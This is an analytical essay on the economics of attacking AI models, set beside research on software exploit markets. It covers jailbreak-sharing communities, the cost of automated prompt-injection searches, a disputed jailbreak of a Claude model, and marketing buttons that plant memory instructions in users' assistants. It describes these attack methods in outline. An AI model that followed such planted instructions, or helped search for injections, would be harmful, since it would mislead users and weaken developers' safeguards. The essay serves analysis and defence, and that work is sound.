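In their model, the number of machines that an exploit can reach falls by a steady percentage as owners install patches, and the attacker's revenue falls with it. Running costs are negligible, but each new exploit requires a large payment up front, so the attacker keeps the same exploit for long periods and only occasionally switches to a new one. The attacker should switch later if the new exploit costs more to develop, and sooner if each machine yields more revenue or the new exploit reaches machines that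 the old one could not. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches hardly any new machines, so attackers should almost never build one.

The Symantec data covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Allodi and colleagues compared pairs of attacks on similar machines to see whether the later attack used the same vulnerability as the earlier one. In every category of software, repeats of the same vulnerability were the most common kind of pair. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one only after around 800 days. Among pairs of attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

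*Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) similarly reports that attackers reuse the same exploits for about 600 days before replacing them on a large scale. Exploit kits, the packaged attack tools that criminals trade, contained only three or four exploits each in the years before the paper, even though tens of thousands of vulnerabilities were known.

In one apparent exception to the model, attackers in the Symantec data used two different vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7. Allodi and colleagues found that the published code for the second exploit was essentially the first exploit rearranged, with different variable names. Making it took almost no work, so using it was consistent with the model. Rewording an attack on a language model is closer to this case than to building a new exploit, and another language model can do the rewording. Attackers on AI systems may therefore vary their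 attacks much more often than the attackers in the Symantec data did.

Other explanations also fit the evidence. Symantec's records don't identify the attackers, and Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that new exploits might be rare because few people can write them, or because criminals struggle to find suppliers. Their main regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The long lives of these exploits also depended on slow patching. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which patching 90% of vulnerable machines could take more than six months. The developer of a hosted AI model can change it for every customer at once, so there is no good reason to expect attack templates to last two years.

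### Cheap tailoring and small victims

Language models can also change the economics of attacking ordinary software. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) starts from almost the same formula: the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and building an exploit. Criminals concentrate on popular programs because a program with 10,000 users is probably easier to break than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier.

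The cost of human labor also explains why criminals treat all their victims alike. Ransomware encrypts everybody's files because nearly everybody wants their files back, even though many victims have something on their computers that they would pay more to protect. Finding it used to require a person to read through each victim's data. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it profitable to find flaws in obscure programs and to tailor attacks to individuals.

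They measured what some of this would cost at the time:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for $270. It reported 54 vulnerabilities, of which 19 were real and three were severe. That is $90 in model fees for each severe flaw, plus the researchers' time checking the reports.
- Cheap models searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for $60 to $100 and found about twice as many passwords as a conventional tool, which cost $1.50. Searching the same emails for blackmail material required a stronger model and would have cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars for each of the 150 employees.
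- A model operated a bank's website through 11 clicks and 7 text entries to make a $500 transfer. This cost about $3. The real site asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, so the attack would have failed there.

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues considered several of these attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. They expected that to change, because GPT-4o mini already found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. In the banking test, though, three dollars is already a small price for a chance at $500, and the confirmation step protects the customer.

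Cheap tailoring can earn more than reusing a template unchanged. In the invented example, if having a model personalise each attempt adds 20 cents to the cost and raises the success rate from 0.5% to 2%, the average gain per attempt rises from 15 cents to 70 cents. An attacker could also combine the two by keeping the fixed part of a template and having a model fill the slots for each victim. It would then be worth attacking the people whom Herley's targeted attacker would have ignored.

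### What it costs to find a working injection

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) is one of very few studies that report what a successful attack on an AI agent costs. Its method for training models to resist prompt injection uses an automated search to find strong injections, then trains the model to answer as it would have without them.

An automated search attacked the newly trained model in 80 cases from AgentDojo, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The search tried up to 800 injections per case and succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% for the same model trained with the earlier Meta SecAlign method. A successful search cost $34.90 on average, up from $5.92 without the new training, and the median cost rose from $2.56 to $13.20.

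These averages greatly understate the effect of the defence because they leave out failed searches. An 8.8% success rate on 80 cases means seven successes, and an attacker would also have paid for the 73 failures. If each failed search used all 800 attempts at the same cost per attempt as the successful ones, each success would cost roughly $1,300, compared with about $17 by the same calculation without the new training. On this rough estimate, the defence made a success nearly 80 times as expensive, rather than six times.

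An attacker who knew to stop each search after about 96 attempts would spend around $300 per success instead of $1,300, because four of the seven successes took no more attempts than that. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only seven successes.

The price of the search can also fall much faster than defences improve, so a figure like $34.90 can quickly go out of date. That figure comes from using Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks. Chen, Peng and colleagues also released a version that uses cheaper models and can run all 80 cases for less than $200, even if every search fails. Each attempt costs about a third of a cent, compared with about 15 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They don't report whether the cheaper version finds the same seven injections, but if it did, each would cost less than $30.

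In the cost model, these are all fixed costs. Each search was for an injection that would work in one case, and nobody tested whether the successful injections would work in others. If an attacker can turn one of them into a template and use it thousands of times, even $1,300 adds little to the cost of each use.

Defenders can spread fixed costs in the same way. Chen, Peng and colleagues first ran their attack search while training a small Llama model, which took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips. They saved the injections and used them to train a model more than three times as large, which took 7 hours on 8 chips because they didn't have to repeat the search. The $34.90 and 8.8% figures come from this second model. They have published the collection, so other developers can train on it without running the search themselves.

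They also suggest that developers could raise attackers' costs by making their best models refuse to write injections. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash complied. Refusals will make searching more expensive only if the models that comply are noticeably worse at it.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

Reflection's tests showed that a template can work well on one model and not at all on another. The cost model doesn't account for this because it treats attempts as independent.

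This helps an attacker who can stop early, though it doesn't change the expected profit from a fixed number of attempts, because averages add up whether or not the attempts are related. Suppose a copied template has a one in ten chance of working against a given product, and that if it works, it succeeds 5% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.5%, and 10,000 attempts still make an average profit of $1,500. But the copier can make 100 attempts for $10 and give up if none succeeds. This raises the expected profit to almost $2,400, because the copier avoids spending $1,000 on a template that doesn't work.

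Success rates also fall as people use an attack. The clearest evidence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protected a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and tried to break into each other's accounts. Players could read every attack made on them. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed the game's 563,349 attack records. Owners who returned within a week of a breach changed their defences in 78% of cases. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players.

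The finder can lose more from a gradual decline like this than from a sudden fix. If the success rate in the invented example halved every ten days, attempts would stop being profitable after about 13 days. The attacker would have earned about $840 by then, compared with $1,500 from ten days at the full rate. Every copier's attempts give defenders another chance to notice the attack, so a finder who wants to use a template for a long time has good reason to keep it secret.

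However, a fix may not end an attack, so "fixed after ten days" can be optimistic. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents took turns attacking and repairing ordinary software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of them, the repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch and found another way in. These rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials, and repairing code is different from retraining a model.

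If attackers can get around fixes cheaply, finders look better off than in the simple model. Suppose the finder can adapt the template to each fix for $1,000. The finder earns that back in less than a week, so even with a new fix every ten days, the finder makes a $500 profit each time. Someone who copied the template without understanding it can't adapt it and has to wait for another free copy. Fast fixes may then hurt copiers more than finders, which is the opposite of the conclusion from the simple example.

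Account bans raise the cost of each attempt in the model. If a new account costs $5 and the developer bans it after 20 attempts, each attempt costs an extra 25 cents, and both the finder and the copier lose money. To stay profitable, the attacker would need more than 33 attempts from each account. Bans work best against jailbreaks, because someone who hides an injection in a web page doesn't need an account with the AI developer.

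The last assumption is that attackers want money. Carlini and colleagues also list curiosity, ideology, sabotage, spying and national security as motives. Lower success rates may do little to stop attackers with these motives. At a success rate of 0.1% and 10 cents per attempt, an attacker with a free template spends about $100 per success. A fraudster who makes $50 from each victim would lose money, but an intelligence agency could easily afford it, and so could someone who needs only one successful jailbreak to get dangerous instructions.

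Players of Tensor Trust competed for a virtual balance rather than real money, but they still copied attacks that worked. Within a week, they reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating in the game but had never reached them. They hardly ever reused attacks that had narrowly failed. Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking others, so free access to working attacks mainly gave existing attackers more to use. The game allowed and rewarded attacks, so people may be less willing to copy them where doing so is a crime.

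For some finders, the reward is recognition. Allodi and colleagues deliberately leave the unit of revenue in their model open so that it can include praise on hacker forums. Someone who wants praise can earn all of it by publishing a template once, and will have it before the developer has time to fix anything.

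## How attacks spread without being sold

Someone who finds an attack can give it away and still use it. A public post may lead the developer to fix the weakness sooner, but that matters little to someone who found the attack for fun or wants the credit.

### Why people give attacks away

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the weeks after ChatGPT came out. The interviewees included researchers, an artist, a penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm these models might do. Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but this partly reflects how they found their interviewees. They approached the people who posted most about jailbreaking and asked them to suggest others, a method that would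 have been unlikely to reach anyone who kept attacks secret in order to use them.

Some of the researchers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) became interested in attacking models after entering a competition, and others after seeing ordinary users try to jailbreak chatbots.

People can build a reputation by publishing attacks quickly. According to Inie and colleagues, public demonstrations of failures appeared within hours whenever a big technology company released a new model, and a few "superusers" became well known for collecting them. Other people object to the restrictions themselves, and some jailbreakers talk about "liberating" a model.

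People also have a practical reason to share jailbreaks. Commenters often discuss whether a posted jailbreak works, so the poster gets free testers. If it works, other people may produce new versions of it.

### Who can see an attack

Where people share an attack affects both how many others can copy it and how soon a developer can find out about it.

| Where people share it | Who can see it | When a developer can see it |
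|---|---|---|
| Open forum | Anyone | Immediately |
| Closed chat group | Members with an invitation | After joining, or when somebody leaks it |
| Prompt-collection site | Anyone | Immediately, but the attack may already have circulated elsewhere for weeks |
| Research dataset | Anyone, after publication | When the researchers report or publish it, often months after collecting it |
| Competition | The organisers, and other participants if the rules allow | When the organisers pass it on |

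Competitions can spread attacks fairly quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting tests that used attacks from contests Gray Swan held in the first half of that year.

A developer that hosts its own model also receives every jailbreak attempt as a query, even when the jailbreak is secret. But it has to find these attempts in an enormous amount of ordinary traffic, whereas a jailbreak posted on a forum is usually labeled as one and comes with a discussion of how well it works.

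### JailbreakHub and the jailbreaks of 2023

The most detailed account of how jailbreaks spread, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is now three years old. It introduced JailbreakHub, a system for collecting and testing the prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three subreddits (topic forums on Reddit), six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-collection sites and two existing datasets. The study counted 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks.

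For most of these they relied on labels that users had chosen, such as a "jailbreak" tag. Three people then classified a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. Their agreement shows that people can recognise a jailbreak consistently, but not how often the users' labels were right.

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which shared only one. But 28 accounts, 3.5% of the total, refined and shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days. They averaged nine each and supplied roughly 18% of the jailbreaks. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4. Similarly, in Gray Swan's Arena, four of the five most reusable groups of attacks each came from one person.

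Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", their term for clusters of similar texts. They compared every pair of jailbreaks by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, linked pairs that scored above 0.5 for similarity, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. Dziemian and colleagues later grouped the Arena's attacks by meaning. Comparing characters is better for finding copies, because people who independently have the same idea seldom write the same sentences.

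About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, these clusters involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suggest that effective jailbreaks spread and the rest disappear. Their tests give this little support, because jailbreaks from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the smaller ones. Larger clusters would also tend to last longer because the more posts a cluster has, the earlier its first post and the later its last post are likely to be.

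For the main test, the researchers took five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest clusters and combined them with 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade its models to answer. They asked each question five times with each jailbreak, making 107,250 attempts per model. An attempt succeeded if the model answered the question.

The average success rate of 68.5% on GPT-3.5 overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because the model answered 41% of the questions without one. Many were about subjects such as political lobbying, where it hardly ever refused. The effect is clearer for questions about illegal activity. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of these without a jailbreak, 51.7% with an average one and all of them with the best one.

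Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. The researchers ran the main test on the March 2023 versions of the models. GPT-3.5 was almost as vulnerable in June, when the same set of jailbreaks succeeded 67.1% of the time on average, but by November the rate had fallen to 10.3%.

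### From forums to collection sites

Jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached collection sites an average of 23 days later. Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September websites supplied more than 75%.

Shen and colleagues interpret this as a change in users' habits. However, all the jailbreaks they collected after June came from just one of their three collection sites. That site may simply have become popular, or made jailbreaks easier to find by asking users to tag them. The site's security team began an investigation after the researchers raised the problem.

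Jailbreaks that started on Discord spread more slowly. One cluster took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The delay seems to have been deliberate, since Discord users asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They evidently cared how long an attack would last, even though nobody was selling it.

The researchers found these groups by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 servers with the most members, so the study misses groups that avoid such directories. Those groups may well keep their attacks to themselves for longer.

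### Bigger communities and a ban

The jailbreaking subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew quickly after 2023, from about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it to about 141,000 by May 2025, according to *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025). Membership is a poor measure of how many people discover attacks, though, because only 183 accounts in the JailbreakHub data had shared a jailbreak on the subreddit.

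Over the same period, jailbreaks became a smaller part of the general conversation about ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT subreddit. Posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques fell from 3.8% of the total in March 2023 to 0.4%. The researchers think that people stop posting about something when it no longer feels new, and that some discussions move to specialised forums. They left out posts that users or moderators had removed, so stricter moderation could produce the same decline as a loss of interest.

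*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi et al., 2025) collected 198 distinct attacks from public channels between January and May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from security forums. The study monitored only three subreddits, and r/ChatGPTJailbreak was not one of them, so these figures don't show that jailbreakers had moved from Reddit to Discord.

Gasmi and colleagues rewrote every attack in 71 ways, including in other languages and in codes, and tried each version on nine models. The attacks succeeded in only 2% of tests, and another 45% of the responses were ambiguous or only partly compliant. An attacker who chose well would probably do better, since some rewrites probably ruined attacks that worked in their original form.

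They also gave each attack a risk score out of 100, based on its potential harm, sophistication and adoption. None scored above 47. The researchers suggest that people keep the most dangerous attacks in private or criminal forums. That may be true, but they looked only at public channels in English, and they would have found the same result if hardly any such attacks existed.

Ordinary users' jailbreaks may not be very sophisticated either. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) compared about 104,000 conversations, sampled from 2.2 million, on measures such as vocabulary and readability. Jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than normal conversations. But they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic, which leaves out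 polite requests for something dangerous and includes exchanges of insults.

Users who can't write a sophisticated attack can still copy one. Creo and colleagues worry that researchers will publish attacks more complex than ordinary users would think of, and that many people will use them before developers can respond. Their data describe past user behavior, so they can't show how likely this is.

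In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 members. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, reports that Reddit cited its Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of the site. At about the same time, the social network X announced new terms that would take effect on January 15, 2026. They prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and allowed X to close violators' accounts.

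PiunikaWeb reported, without giving numbers, that former members of the subreddit were already moving to Discord and that some were putting their prompts on decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove them. The ban probably had the most effect on people who only wanted to copy a working prompt, since they had the least reason to look for a new group.

### Pliny the Liberator and Claude Fable 5

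Reputation can encourage people to publish attacks quickly. For example, a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator usually announces successes in public, but withheld one technique in July 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. Within days, Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method using several AI agents and said it had produced useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny also posted screenshots and what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

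Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already public. According to the company, Pliny had persuaded the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the classifiers. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous material.

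Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. Broadly, it includes talking a model out of a refusal. Anthropic was using a narrower meaning, in which the user must also defeat the classifiers and get substantial help with something very dangerous. Pliny could have jailbroken the model in the broad sense without meeting Anthropic's definition.

Outsiders have a harder time telling which model answered. Fable passes flagged requests to an older model, in this case Claude Opus 4.8, so a screenshot of a conversation with Fable may show an answer from Opus. This could explain Anthropic's first objection, although the company did not give this reason in its statement to SecurityWeek. Anthropic can check its logs, but it has an obvious stake in the result.

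Counting public announcements of jailbreaks will probably overstate how many attacks work, because a jailbreaker gets the most attention when a model launches, before anybody has checked the result. Many readers will only have seen the claim that an attack worked. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), for example, treated it as settled that somebody had got around the model's restriction on cyberattacks. Announcements may also overstate how many attacks other people can reuse. Screenshots from the jailbreaker Pliny showed the model's answers, but anyone who wanted similar answers would still have needed the method that produced them.

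### Copied injections in real use

Microsoft (2026) found a clear case of ordinary businesses using copied attacks against other people's AI assistants for marketing. People also share attacks on models in jailbreak forums, but the forums don't show anyone using a copied attack against someone else's assistant.

The businesses had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the business as a trustworthy source. Many assistants keep such notes between conversations, so a single click could affect the advice the visitor received weeks later.

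Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in emailed links. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the companies was a security vendor.

The requests closely fit the definition of an attack template, because the instruction to remember stayed much the same while each company filled in its own name and web address. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate the buttons, including ready-made code and website plug-ins, so the companies didn't have to copy the text by hand. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to get AI assistants to mention a site more often.

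When copying an attack takes no more than installing a plug-in, it doesn't have to work often to be worth trying.

Microsoft's figures show that companies copied the attack widely, but not whether it worked. Microsoft counted attempts, and does not report how many assistants stored the instruction or recommended a company because of it. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its Copilot assistant.

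The method is also an unusual kind of prompt injection, because the hidden instruction reaches the assistant as though the user had typed it, rather than in a web page the assistant reads. Training a model to distrust web pages would probably not help much, since the instruction would look like an ordinary request from the user.

But copying made the attack easier to find. All 50 requests used similar language about remembering or trusting a source, and Microsoft published searches that companies can run to find such links in their email and chat messages. If Microsoft found its examples with similar searches, it may have missed versions with different wording.

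None of the companies hid who they were, since they wanted to promote their own names. They may have seen the buttons as a new form of search-engine marketing, which is how the makers of the tools presented them. People who would never knowingly attack a customer's computer may copy an attack that looks like advertising.

### What developers gain from open sharing

AI developers have used public jailbreaks since the beginning. Inie and colleagues found that superusers' collections quickly became a resource for the companies, which urgently needed people to test their models and had few testers of their own.

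The JailbreakHub results may show a developer making use of this. When the researchers combined known jailbreaks with harmless questions, such as a simple sum, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused to answer, apparently because it was reacting to the fixed part of the template. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. OpenAI could have found the jailbreaks on public forums or in its own records. Light rewording made many of them work again.

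Three jailbreaks sampled from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, and two of them came from Discord. One would expect this if developers block the attacks they see most often, but three examples are too few to show that they do.

Developers don't always act on free warnings. Fire and colleagues tested a jailbreak that had been on Reddit for more than seven months and found that it still worked on many leading models. They developed a stronger version and reported it to several developers. Some never replied, while others said the problem was outside the scope of their bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws). The paper doesn't give success rates or name the companies that ignored the warning, so it is hard to tell how serious the failure was.

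Developers can also ask people to report attacks privately. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. This warns the company without giving everyone else a copy of the attack, but it works only if finders are willing to give up some of the public attention.

Public collections are also useful as test data. Shen and colleagues released all 1,405 jailbreaks so that developers could test models against them, and planned to update the collection twice a year. They accepted that the collection could help attackers, but thought it more important to make developers aware of the problem. The jailbreaks were already online, although some came from Discord servers whose members had tried to stop them from spreading further.

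A fixed test set like this soon becomes less useful, as the older prompt-injection benchmarks did. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new attacks, which open forums provide for free.

Closed groups are worse for developers than open forums when it comes to warning, because members can copy attacks without the developer finding out. If Reddit's ban mainly moved the most committed jailbreakers to Discord, it made attacks harder for casual users to find, but it also kept developers from seeing as much of what the most skilled people were doing.

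## What research on software exploit markets found

Selling an attack is much harder than giving it away in a forum post, because the seller has to convince a buyer that it is worth paying for without revealing how it works. People have traded software exploits for decades, and research on that trade shows which kinds of attack sell, to whom and for how much.

### Why an exploit is hard to sell

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes two attempts to sell a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw that has no patch yet. Miller had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years and wanted a legal buyer.

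The first exploit was for a flaw in a common Linux program. A friend of Miller's with government contacts looked for buyers in return for 10% of the price. One organisation bid $10,000. Another agreed to Miller's price of $80,000 so quickly that Miller suspected the price was too low. But the buyer would pay only if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and it needed the exploit to test this, so Miller handed it over. Two weeks later the buyer was still testing, and Miller had no money and no way to take the exploit back. They settled on $50,000, whether or not the exploit worked on that version.

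The second exploit, for Microsoft PowerPoint, belonged to an acquaintance. Miller guessed that a government might pay $50,000 for it or a company $20,000. He received offers as low as $5,000 and agreed on $12,000 with a security company. Microsoft patched the flaw before they could complete the sale, 24 days after the acquaintance found it.

Both sales ran into the problem that a buyer can't judge an exploit without seeing it but no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Even a description can give too much away. If the seller mentions that the flaw affects every version of a program starting with a certain one, the buyer can look for it in what changed in that version.

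Miller suggested a way to demonstrate an exploit without revealing it. The buyer and seller meet, and the buyer installs a fresh copy of the software on the seller's computer. The seller then attacks it over a cable and takes the computer home. This is slow and expensive, and the seller could still cheat by using doctored hardware.

A seller can at least prove who had the exploit first by publishing a hash, a short string that anyone with the file can compute but no one can turn back into the file. Miller did this during the first sale, in a bogus email to a public mailing list. But a hash doesn't stop a dishonest buyer from using the exploit. The seller's only real threat is to publish the flaw, which destroys its value for both of them.

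The buyer also has to trust the seller. Buyers pay most for exclusive rights, but the seller still knows the exploit and could secretly sell it again. Fortune (2016) reported that the broker Exodus Intelligence offered a possible quarterly bonus to researchers who kept quiet about what they had sold. This partly addresses the problem, because a seller who expects more money next quarter has a reason to keep the secret.

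Other market designs avoid some of these problems. Miller discusses five that Rainer Böhme had proposed:

- In a bug challenge, a software vendor offers a reward for flaws in its own product.
- In a bug auction, the vendor uses bidding to set the reward.
- Brokers buy flaws from the people who find them and pass them on.
- Exploit derivatives are contracts that pay a fixed sum if a certain security event happens, such as somebody revealing a flaw in a named program.
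- Cyber-insurance pays customers for losses from attacks.

Derivatives deal with the information problem best. A researcher who finds a flaw can buy the contracts, publish the flaw and collect the money without having to show it to a buyer first. But Miller expected other traders to notice when a well-known researcher started buying, which would drive up the price. The market would also need many participants. Derivatives reward people for making flaws public, so they are no use to a buyer who wants a flaw to stay secret.

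In *Vulnerability markets*, the abstract of a 2005 talk at the hacker conference 22C3, Böhme describes the actual market as "neither structured nor liquid". Miller's experience fits that description. Miller needed personal contacts to find a buyer, and found published price estimates ranging from $5,000 to $250,000 for a flaw in Internet Explorer.

### Who buys exploits and what they pay

Software vendors buy flaws through bug bounties to fix them, and they usually pay less than other buyers. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, cites an earlier study in which most of Google's rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser were $1,000 or less.

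Brokers who supply governments advertise far higher prices for a working exploit and the seller's silence. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, lists the Dubai broker Crowdfense's prices for phone exploits, and Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, compares offers for messaging app exploits. SecurityWeek covered the offers of Operation Zero, a Russian broker.

| Broker | Target | Highest advertised price |
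|---|---|---|
| Crowdfense | iPhone | $7 million |
| Crowdfense | Android phone | $5 million |
| Crowdfense | WhatsApp or iMessage | $8 million |
| Crowdfense | Telegram | $4 million |
| Advanced Security Solutions | Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp | $2 million |
| Operation Zero | Telegram | $4 million |
| Operation Zero | Mobile phone | $20 million |

These are maximum offers that also serve as advertisements, and few sellers have anything that qualifies. An anonymous compilation, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), separates such offers from documented payments. One of the better-documented payments is $900,000 to the company Azimuth for unlocking the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California.

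In February 2026, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero. SecurityWeek reported that the broker had acquired eight zero-day exploits from an executive at a US defence contractor, who went to prison for it. The security company Rescana puts the cryptocurrency payments traced between them at $1.3 million, or about $160,000 per exploit. The executive may have expected more later, so this is only a rough price, but it is less than a hundredth of Operation Zero's top offer. (The case also shows how easily exploits leak. The contractor didn't lose its own copies when the executive sold them.)

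A price of $160,000 is in line with older estimates. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) is a study of zero-day exploits for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. According to its price estimates, as quoted in the blog post *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017), most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, some for up to $300,000, and very few for $1 million.

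Criminals who want to infect as many computers as possible have less use for zero-days, because many people are slow to install patches. They can instead buy an exploit for a flaw that is already public. In the Russian criminal market that Allodi studied, the typical price was around $2,000.

An exploit's price in the criminal market is not much higher than a bounty, but a criminal can sell the same exploit to several customers, while a vendor pays only once. Allodi suggests that some sellers may therefore be better off staying in the criminal market. In the cost model, each sale helps pay the fixed cost of finding the attack, and the seller doesn't have to attack anybody.

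Miller listed factors that affect an exploit's price, based partly on conversations with buyers. An exploit is worth more if many people use the program it targets, if it works reliably on several versions, and if it needs no password and no action by the victim. It is also worth more if the flaw is hard to find and few people know about it, because the exploit will then probably last longer.

SecurityWeek likewise reports that the highest offers are for attacks that work remotely and need no action from the victim. On a modern phone, this usually requires a chain of several exploits, because the phone's defences stop an attacker who has only one. ForkLog adds that Apple and Google now update their software faster, which shortens an exploit's useful life. A shorter life should lower an exploit's value to its buyer, so the higher prices suggest that supply has fallen even further or demand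 has grown.

Ablon and Bogart found that specialists took a median of 22 days to turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. That figure excludes the time spent finding the vulnerability, but they concluded that most of an exploit's price comes from scarcity and from what it lets its owner do, rather than from the work involved.

### How long exploits last and how often others find them

Ablon and Bogart had access to records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. According to Benton's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*, the records came from a company that sells exploits to governments and other customers.

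The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years from the discovery of the flaw. A quarter lasted no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. More than half were still unknown to the public when the study ended, so the average is an estimate from a statistical model.

Some exploits stop working even though nobody else has found the flaw. A vendor may rewrite part of a program for other reasons and unknowingly remove the flaw, so that the exploit works only on older versions.

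Exploits that the company had bought from outsiders lasted an average of 1.4 years, which is probably the more relevant figure for markets. Ablon and Bogart take it as a reason for organisations that want long-lived exploits to develop their own. They don't establish why bought exploits don't last as long, but one would expect this if some sellers had offered the same exploit to other buyers.

It may also explain a disagreement about how long exploits stay useful. Brown, of Exodus, told Motherboard for *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. Exodus buys many of its flaws from outside researchers, so Brown may have been describing a different group of exploits.

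How long an exploit lasts also depends on rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart estimate that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimate a much higher figure, 12.7%, by counting duplicate reports in the records of four software projects.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
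|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | More than 200, held privately by one company | 2,679, reported to Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| What counts as rediscovery | An outsider makes the flaw public | A second party reports the flaw, which can be the vendor itself |
| Period | Fixed intervals, from 90 days to 14 years | From the first report until a patch is public |
| Main result | 5.7% within a year | 12.7% before the patch |
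| Short-term result | 0.9% within 90 days | 6.9% within a month, for Chrome |
| Range | 40% over the full 14 years | 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android |

The gap is even wider over short periods than in the main results. Chrome flaws were roughly eight times as likely to be found again, within a third of the time.

Much of this difference probably comes from which flaws each study included. People who report flaws to Chrome often use the same automated tools, which feed a program junk data until it crashes. Herr and colleagues deliberately counted cases where Google's own tool and an outsider found the same flaw, because criminals can use such tools too. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers look for different flaws and more often find them by hand. A company whose business depends on secret flaws also has good reason to avoid those that others are likely to find.

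Easy flaws seem to be rediscovered more often than hard ones. The bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues data from its own programmes. In that data, 16.9% of the most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% of flaws in the next most severe category. This fits the pattern if less severe flaws are generally easier to find.

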